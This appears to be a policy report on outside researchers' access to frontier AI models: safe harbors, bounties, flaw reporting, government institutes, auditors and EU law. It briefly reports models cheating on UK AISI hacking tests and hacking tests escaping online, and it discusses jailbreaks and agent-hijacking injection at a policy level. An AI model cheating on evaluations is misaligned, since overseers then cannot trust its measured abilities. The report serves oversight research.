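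Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. This is harder to arrange, because an honest test and a real attack can look identical to the developer's monitoring. Somebody has to decide who is a researcher, and the paper offers two ways to keep that decision independent:

- Universities, nonprofits or a public body could approve researchers in advance and give them access through their own accounts. Each organization would answer for any misuse by its people.
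- Developers could run an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes, ideally with outside reviewers.

With advance approval, the professor would apply to the university instead of the developer. But the paper concedes that this would work badly if developers accepted only a few partner organizations.

Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) report in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor. They found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection as of February 2025. They want legislators to require it if companies do not offer it voluntarily.

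### What developers have promised so far

OpenAI widened its terms after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. As of November 2025, it offered safe harbor "for model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy." Under the same policy, researchers must test only systems that are in scope, and jailbreaks are strictly out of scope for rewards. OpenAI probably means to protect people who test for jailbreaks, but a cautious university lawyer would want clearer wording. Researchers must also keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher could publish once the agreed period ended, even if the developer wasn't ready.

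Anthropic promises less. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the company not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination," make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities. The 2024 paper objected to this kind of clause. The policy also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models," although Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks. The bug bounty policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026 also lets the company judge good faith and excludes jailbreaks.

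Klyman and colleagues found in early 2025 that Google and Meta gave legal protection only to security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" but made no explicit legal promise.

In January 2026 HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a set of standard terms that any of its customers can adopt. The statement covers good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome," which goes well beyond security. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report researchers who do this testing, and to exempt them from terms of service that would interfere with the testing. Researchers may lose this protection if they withhold findings until someone pays, or copy a model to build a competing product.

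These terms are better than Anthropic's, but it is unclear whether any frontier developer has accepted them. The launch announcement from HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic as a customer but names no adopters. The AI safe harbor field in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May policy is blank, which suggests that Anthropic had not signed up. HackerOne's terms also do not cover suspensions, though the exemption would give a suspended researcher a good argument on appeal.

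Developers pay selected outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of questions. It gives participants free use of a version of Anthropic's latest model for authorized attacks, which is close to a technical safe harbor. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward in its similar biology program to $50,000. Participants in both programs must sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI (2026) also launched a public program for safety flaws in March, but it excludes jailbreaks. It covers problems such as an attacker's text hijacking a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

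| Route | Accepts jailbreaks? | Top reward | Who can take part | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | No | $20,000 | Anyone who follows the rules | OpenAI, which aims to allow release within 90 days |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal ones | $50,000 | Selected applicants | Subject to a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal ones, on biological threats | $35,000 | Selected applicants | Anthropic, even after it fixes the flaw |
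| Email to Anthropic | Yes | None offered | Anyone | The researcher, who has signed nothing |

### Reporting a flaw

Suppose the professor finds a prompt that makes the new model give detailed, dangerous answers about biology, and it also works on a competitor's model. Software security has settled customs about whom to tell about a flaw and when. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at the 2024 workshop that AI had no such customs, and that it was unclear whether to tell only the developer of a flawed model or also the companies that build products on it.

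In a 2026 paper, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, and there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors with the same problem. Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately.

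Longpre and several co-authors had already argued in 2025 for a broad approach to flaw reporting. They define a flaw as anything that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has caused harm yet. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how shared reporting could work. Researchers would fill in a standard template, and a coordination center would forward each report to the organizations that had subscribed to its subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

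FLARE-AI turns these ideas into an online form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the form directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report. For other flaws, six answers are enough, though a researcher can give up to 30. The researcher can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

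OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form, and 49 experts commented on its design. Nobody has yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't make a developer reply. A service that transmits reports of unrepaired flaws could also attract attackers. The designers reduced this risk by not storing the reports.

The professor could use the form to tell both developers in one afternoon. The main risk is account suspension, because reporting the jailbreak effectively means admitting to breaking the usage policy. Leaving out a name might not help, since the details needed to reproduce the jailbreak may also let the developer find the account in its records. The professor probably has some legal protection if the new model is OpenAI's, but if it is Anthropic's, the professor can rely only on the company's request for reports and its interest in not appearing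 to punish people who respond.

Whether the finding becomes public depends on what the professor has signed. Without a nondisclosure agreement, neither developer can veto a paper, though publishing before OpenAI agrees could forfeit the protection of OpenAI's safe harbor. If the professor had joined Anthropic's bounty program, the company could keep the jailbreak secret indefinitely. A small research group might reasonably accept $35,000 on those terms, but the public would learn nothing from its work. It is usually better for an independent researcher to report the flaw, wait about 90 days, and then publish the finding without the jailbreak's exact wording.

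### Whether a safe harbor would protect attackers

Developers monitor for users who ask for help with weapons, and researchers who test safeguards make the same requests. If claiming to do research were enough to protect an account, users with harmful intentions would make that claim too.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a researcher's conduct, which others could examine afterward. Someone who never reported the flaw, or who broke the law, would have no protection. This answers the objection to a legal safe harbor well. The threat of a civil suit from OpenAI is unlikely to deter a terrorist, so the company gives up very little by promising not to file one.

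Reviewing a researcher's conduct afterward works less well for account suspensions. Suspending an attacker partway through can prevent harm, but a review a month later can't take back an answer the model has already given. For dangerous subjects such as biology, it makes more sense to approve researchers in advance and track what they do. Universities might be reluctant to take this on, because they would be responsible for any misuse and would need staff who understood both the biology and the models. For less dangerous subjects, such as bias or copyright, a fast and fair appeal against a suspension should be enough.

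Well-intentioned research can also cause accidents, as it did when UK AISI's hacking tests escaped. HackerOne's terms protect only research "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public," which for tests of AI agents should include keeping the agents off the open internet. But developers already vet strangers through the bounty programs and let them attack a model's defenses against biological misuse. They could offer the same access to people who want to publish.

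### Open models and public computers

Researchers don't need the developer's permission to study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they have no account for the developer to suspend. They can keep one version for years, remove its safeguards, examine its activations and give other groups the identical model to check the results. Students could get deeper access this way than most evaluators get to closed models.

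The best open-weight models are also close behind the closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the gap was about three months. A group that studies an open model in December can therefore learn a good deal about abilities that closed models had in September.

Researchers can't learn whether a particular closed product is safe by studying an open model. Another company trained the closed product on different data and added its own filters, instructions and monitoring. A jailbreak that works on an open model may also work on a closed one, but researchers can only find out by trying it on the closed product, where they are subject to the usage policy and risk suspension.

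Open weights don't guarantee transparency, either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged about 30 out of 100 on the transparency index, below the average for all companies. The license can also limit what researchers do. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if the user relied on its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

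Large open models need more computing power than most university groups own, and public programs can help. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provides researchers with computing power and other resources, some donated by companies. The 2024 safe harbor paper also proposed that NAIRR host an independent process for approving researchers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which a consortium would design if the legislature supplied the money.

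Neither program can run a closed model without the developer's cooperation, however much computing power it has. AI developers have donated credits for their own models through NAIRR, but researchers who use the credits are still testing the public product on the developer's machines. Public computers would help the professor's group most if it wanted to develop and check a biology test on open models so that it was ready when the closed model went on sale.

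## Bodies that stand between developers and researchers

An intermediary is a body that stands between those who hold money or access and those who want to use it. The basic case for one is that a small research group may be unable to get access by itself. A professor with two students has little to offer a developer in return for early access to a model, and the developer loses nothing by refusing. A larger body might get that access and share some of it, or some of what it learns, with smaller groups.

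Government institutes and an industry association already act as intermediaries between developers and researchers in AI testing. Auditing specialists have proposed another, a lead auditor that would be responsible for a whole audit and hire smaller groups to do parts of it.

| Intermediary | What it decides | What other researchers can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute that receives models on the public's behalf | Which models and dangers to test, and what to publish | Findings, methods and testing software |
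| Industry body that writes guidance for developers | When outsiders are useful, and how much they need to see | A statement of what developers expect of them |
| Lead auditor that subcontracts specialists | Who does each part of an audit, and on what terms | Paid work and limited access |

An intermediary can turn a researcher away on its own authority, but it usually needs the developer's agreement to let one in.

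### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that tests frontier models, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It received £240 million from the British government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

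The AI Security Institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains. No law entitles it to see them. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how it chose its work in its first year. It concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available, and on dangers that could do the most harm or that fell in areas where a government had special expertise, such as national security. It did not certify models as safe, because it thought the science was too immature.

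The institute planned its tests in tiers. Automated tests would look for signs of trouble within a few days, though checking and reporting the results would take the process to one or two weeks. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of testing with more human effort, and a very worrying one to several weeks of work by experts. The institute called this its ideal end state, but it has not always had the time. In 2025 it had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, barely enough for the lightest tier.

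The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal about AI in general. Its December 2025 trends report found that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In July 2026 the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Researchers elsewhere can check their own results for the same problem.

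The government is less open about which models the institute has seen. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Outside researchers can also use the institute's methods. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers how to choose an existing test, run it and fix errors in it. The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of how much a model helps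 people carry out a task.

The professor could therefore use the institute's software and the network's guide to run a standard biology questionnaire on a public model. The group would need other guidance, and probably more money, to learn whether the model would help a novice in a real laboratory. The institute does not appear to have a scheme that would give the professor access to an unreleased model.

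### Britain's access in 2026

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had received the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

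Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official defended the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

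On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the public still could not tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI had resumed sharing everything. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the government had spent weeks working with American officials and the developers to keep its access. Asked how long it would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

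Neither money nor expertise would have protected the institute from this. Its American counterpart has a much smaller budget but is in the country where the developers are based.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration founded the American institute, part of the Commerce Department, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total for this year at about $15 million, because half of a $10 million government loan falls in this year.

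The center's access also depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, bringing in all five major American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

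Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to CAISI. Experts from several government agencies can take part in the center's tests, some of which may take place in classified facilities. A biologist at another federal agency could therefore test a model before its release, while one at a university would have to wait for the public version.

As a civilian agency, the center was able to share some findings with the public and other researchers until June, when the administration told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had still not resumed publishing.

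The halt was one of several changes that brought the center's work closer to the White House or further from public view:

- In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the center has had no permanent director since.
- In May the Commerce Department's announcement of the new agreements disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).
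- In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next month.
- In October a report emerged that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- In November the administration refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

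Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and the center also tests for biological and chemical weapons. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. But neither point is a reason to keep outsiders from reading the framework under which the tests take place. An evaluator who wants to repeat the government's work, or avoid duplicating it, now has very little information to work from.

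Each institute can partly compensate when the other isn't publishing. They jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The British institute seems to have published the results after late July, when the center had stopped issuing its own reports. Publication may have been easy to approve because the assessment found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American ones. A joint report critical of OpenAI or Anthropic would better test whether one government can publish findings that the other will not.

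The center also has limited influence over what happens after a test. Transformer found that the center played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to put export controls on Mythos and Fable and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen to it. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has asked for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, so OpenAI does not seem to see it as a threat.

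### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has written down when it thinks outsiders are useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), dated August 4, names no individual authors. It mainly describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or have considered, so the companies that outsiders would assess are also the source of the guidance on when to invite them. (The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, by contrast, came from evaluators.)

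Under the guidance, an outside assessment can serve three functions. The first is confirmation, in which the outsider checks the developer's work by rerunning the same test, judging whether the test measures what it is supposed to, or examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR did the last of these when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The second, which the Forum calls robustness, is to examine a safety claim by a different method, either with the assessor's own tests or by attacking the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which experts help the developer with work it lacks the staff or knowledge to do.

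Suppose a new model scores just below the level on a developer's biology test at which the company would add stronger safeguards. Under the guidance, this would be a good result to repeat, because a small mistake could change the decision. One outsider might find that the score changes when the questions are reworded slightly. Another might ask whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The specialized nonprofit could use its own questions instead. These checks catch different errors, so a developer that pays for one has not necessarily covered the others.

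The Forum recommends outside help especially for models near a dangerous level of ability, new kinds of safeguards, and highly specialized or classified subjects. It says a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous level. But the developer usually decides how far away the model is. If its tests badly underestimate the model's abilities, it may conclude that a targeted check is enough, when an independent test would have been the best way to find the mistake.

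The guidance never requires a developer to bring in an outside assessor at a set score, date or event. Developers engage assessors "where appropriate," and the appropriate depth depends on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The Forum defends this flexibility by noting that standards do not exist yet, few organizations can do the work, and its members want different things from outsiders. A rigid rule could send scarce evaluators to minor updates while a more dangerous model waited.

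The Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information they need, and only after they show that they can protect it. Apollo Research proposes instead that assessors get the same access as the developer's own testers by default. The two rules could lead to the same access in easy cases, but when the parties disagree, assessors under the Forum's rule have to prove that they need information they have never seen.

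The Forum also says that a company's own staff can carry out an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the team that did the original tests. Brundage and colleagues reject this for audits because they do not consider an internal audit department independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. An internal team can find real problems but needs its employer's consent to make them public.

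The guidance leaves several of the hardest issues to later work, including how assessors should share their findings and who should pay them. A newer body, the Appia Foundation, may fill in some of the technical detail. OpenAI helped found it, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. With common criteria, evaluators would not each have to invent their own, and their results would be easier to compare. But the criteria could also leave out questions that developers would rather not answer, so it matters who else helps write them.

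### Lead auditors and subcontractors

Few organizations have all the skills needed to audit a whole company, which may include knowledge of biology, computer security, the inner workings of models and how a company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the scope, tests, conclusions and report, and to hire specialists for the parts it can't do. For example, a large accounting firm might lead and bring in an AI evaluator through a "flow-down" agreement, which passes duties in the main contract on to the subcontractor.

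This arrangement could suit small groups. If the accounting firm hired the professor's group to run the biology tests, the professor would not have to negotiate with the developer or build a secure office. The firm would already have access and know what the developer's security team wanted. The developer's staff would deal with one organization instead of ten.

The professor would give up some freedom in return. The lead auditor would decide which tests to include in the audit and how much weight to give their results in the final report. The professor would probably have to accept the confidentiality terms the lead had negotiated. The lead auditor and the developer could therefore both edit a finding before anyone else read it.

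An audit can also be divided so that different subcontractors see different parts of the company, which protects the developer because no subcontractor could steal everything. But a subcontractor might then miss a problem that is visible only when the parts are put together. For example, a biology tester who finds that a filter sometimes fails might not learn that the security team has seen the same fault. Brundage and colleagues make the lead responsible for catching such gaps and want it to see the results of security checks even when another firm did them under a separate contract.

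Subcontracting could also help with conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently worked for a developer could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who holds no shares in the company, as long as they disclose any of their own. They acknowledge that the lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, so they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

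This is still a proposal, and no full audit of a frontier developer has yet tested whether a lead auditor would hire small university groups or just a few familiar firms. The lead auditor has an incentive to choose familiar firms. If it hopes for another contract, it has reason to avoid a subcontractor known for embarrassing developers, even if the developer never asks it to.

### Social Science One and the faulty Facebook data

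The best-documented attempt to put an independent body between a technology company and researchers is Social Science One. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded it in April 2018, soon after the scandal over the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. Facebook agreed to supply data on how its platform affected elections and democracy, and several American foundations agreed to pay for the research.

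King and Persily separated the people who knew Facebook's secrets from the people who would publish. A small group of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook had, and choose topics. They would give up the right to publish from that information themselves. Other researchers would then apply through academic peer review, and those chosen could publish without Facebook's approval.

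The founders had expected to deliver the main dataset in about two months, but it took 20. Facebook worried that the data could reveal what individual people had read, so it eventually added random noise to the numbers. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw because so little data had arrived. The dataset came out in February 2020 and covered about 38 million links that people had shared on Facebook, with figures on how many users had seen or clicked on them.

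In September 2021, after researchers had been working with the data for about a year and a half, Facebook admitted to them that the American figures left out about half of its users in the country. The missing users were those whose activity did not reveal a clear political leaning. The remaining users were more politically engaged than average, so anyone using the data to study misinformation among ordinary Americans could have reached the wrong answer.

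Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the fault by comparing Facebook's data with a report the company had recently published. Facebook called it a technical error, and there is no need to assume it was deliberate. Social Science One had carefully vetted the researchers but had no independent way to check what Facebook gave them. A government institute or lead auditor would have the same problem if a developer mistakenly gave it the wrong version of a model or incomplete records.

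### Meta's study of the 2020 election

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) collaborated more closely with two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both chaired committees at Social Science One. They chose 15 more academics for their expertise, without an open competition. Facebook announced the project on August 31, 2020, about nine weeks before the vote.

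The team could do experiments that no outsider could have done alone. One involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. This group spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. The first four papers from the project appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, almost three years after the experiments began.

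Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In his *Science* article, *Independence by Permission* (2023), he called the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for later work because the academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. They could not ask for data they did not know existed, and Meta had little reason to tell them everything about how its systems worked.

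In reply, the academics point to rules that they agreed with Meta in advance and described in the papers. They took no pay from the company, though it covered the costs of the research. They registered their plans before the analysis, so nobody could change the question unnoticed to get a better answer. The lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Meta could check the papers for privacy and legal problems but had promised not to block a paper because of its findings.

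Both sides can be right, because the publishing rules protected the findings and Wagner's complaint is mostly about who shaped the research questions. A stricter publishing rule would not have helped academics who did not know which records to request. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where it could reach its own conclusions about the Hugging Face attack but could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

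A later dispute shows how this can affect a result. In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had changed its ordinary algorithm during the experiment as part of its emergency measures around the election. They estimated that the changes cut users' exposure to misinformation by roughly a quarter. If so, the experiment compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual. The original paper had cautioned that results might differ outside a polarized election campaign. But readers needed to know about the emergency changes to judge how much, and Meta knew far more about those changes than anyone else.

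### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulators, not companies, choose which researchers get access to non-public data from large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether to approve them.

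Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they need the data and can protect it, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The project must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or assess what a platform is doing to address one.

Once the coordinator approves a project, it sends the platform a legally binding request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. A platform that refuses can face a fine, whereas under Social Science One, Facebook could delay for more than a year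 and the academics could only complain.

The process is not quick. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms. They allow the coordinator 80 working days to decide on an application. If the platform then objects and both sides use their full time, the whole procedure takes 142 days:

112 + 15 + 15 = 142

Eighty working days are 16 weeks. A study of a long-running social network can wait 20 weeks, but the professor whose model is due for release in three weeks would need some form of approval in advance, with only the choice of model left to settle.

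The clearest results so far concern a different part of Article 40, which covers public data and does not require a coordinator's approval. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine shows that refusing access can be expensive, but it is not evidence that researchers have received data they can rely on. Access to non-public data has been possible for only 13 months, and the election study took almost three times as long to produce its first papers.

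### What a go-between adds and what it costs

Intermediaries can obtain access that most researchers can't, and there is some evidence that this access is useful. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, and found that they listed several weaknesses discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the American center. OpenAI says that tests by both institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. The American center may report its findings in private, so the comparison does not prove that it finds less. The evidence also does not show how many of the same weaknesses a private evaluator would have found with equal access.

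The benefits for security are harder to measure. A developer can probably watch one government institute more closely than a hundred university groups, and an institute with its own security staff probably loses fewer secrets. But nobody has published a comparison of leaks with and without an intermediary. In 2026 the UK institute's hacking tests accidentally reached the open internet, so government vetting does not guarantee a safe test.

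Delay is the best-documented drawback, because anyone can count the months between the promise of a dataset and its release. It is less certain how much of the delay the intermediary caused. Facebook's privacy problem would have existed without Social Science One, and a professor asking alone might never have received the data. Intermediaries can also be slow to account for their own work. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the UK institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a parliamentary committee's request to meet, and had then offered a date when members were unavailable.

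An intermediary's priorities can narrow the questions researchers get to ask. In its first year, the UK institute listed AI's effects on individuals and society among its main subjects. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The American center's mission changed in a similar direction that June. Oduro (2025) objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the center had moved from working with academics and civil society toward serving as industry's main contact in government, and that it had never dealt adequately with discrimination.

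The change of focus is documented, but its effect on research is mostly inferred. A government institute has good reasons to specialize in weapons and hacking, since it has secret information about them that universities lack. The professor's biology project would fit its interests well. A colleague who studies whether models treat job applicants unfairly would have to look elsewhere. Nobody has counted how many such studies never took place.

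Relying on a single intermediary also makes testing easier to stop. The White House had to ask only two companies to keep new models from Britain's testers, and one instruction stopped the American center's public reports. If several independent groups had held the same access, officials would have had to silence each of them. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for a large pool of auditors, though a larger pool also means more people who could leak a secret.

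Access can also depend on a single regulator. Many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator rules on a large share of the applications under Article 40. But its criteria are set out in a public law, and rejected applicants can challenge its decisions in court, which researchers rejected by a developer, an industry association or a lead auditor generally have no right to do.

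## What the law requires of developers and auditors

The Digital Services Act lets researchers in Europe apply to a regulator for data from social networks and search engines. The main laws on frontier AI contain nothing similar. They mostly cover what a developer must tell the government and the public, and only some of them involve outsiders in checking that information.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that sell general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how the makers of the most advanced models can meet those duties. The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect models itself. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers.

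| | EU code of practice | European Commission inspections | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer let an outsider in? | Yes, if it signed the code, with two exceptions | Yes, if the Commission demands it | Yes, every year | No |
| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer | The Commission | The developer | The developer, if it wants one |
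| Who pays? | No rule on fees; the developer supplies computing power and support | No explicit rule; presumably the Commission | The developer | No rule |
| What may the outsider see? | Whatever is "appropriate" | Whatever the inspection needs, including the weights | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No rule |
| Who receives the results? | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The Commission | The state and the public, after the developer's redactions | No outside results; the developer publishes its own framework |

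### The EU code of practice

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's final text, which dates from July 2025. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test these models for each "systemic risk", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, in addition to running their own tests. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

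Independent evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But the code doesn't forbid fees or define when a fee creates dependence. Evaluators also need relevant expertise, security procedures and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them.

The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Under the code, access can include the model's activations, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, five times as long as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra. This is not a fixed minimum, so a shorter test does not automatically violate the code.

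Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available, so the companies being assessed help set the standard for how much an assessor may see. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and propose levels AL1 to AL3 to fill that gap.

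The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets much more information than the public. A developer must normally send it an unredacted report by the time the model goes on sale, though the office can allow a delay of 15 business days for most of the contents. The report must explain the choice of evaluator, describe the evaluator's access and include any available outside findings. Evaluators can instead describe their access directly to the AI Office, where they could also complain about limits such as a four-day test.

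The public gets only a summary of the developer's report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the code, evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings, but they must still follow any confidentiality terms they have already accepted, including those in restrictive access agreements.

### When a developer can skip the outside test

A developer can go without an outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must have been on sale before the code appeared or have completed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

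- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models would materially raise the risk.

This exception makes sense for minor updates, but it shouldn't cover a model that sets records on dangerous tasks. A model exempted this way has not completed the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as the comparison for the next model. That should stop a series of small gains from adding up without an outside check.

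But the developer runs the quick tests and makes the comparison, so the exception has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, which can ask for more samples of the test results.

The code also makes an exception for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

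There are so few specialized evaluators that a developer could easily fail to find one even after an honest search. A search could also fail because the developer offered unattractive dates or confidentiality terms, and the code doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases. Tighter rules on who counts as qualified would leave less room for argument, and the European Commission has invited experts to a workshop to help develop them.

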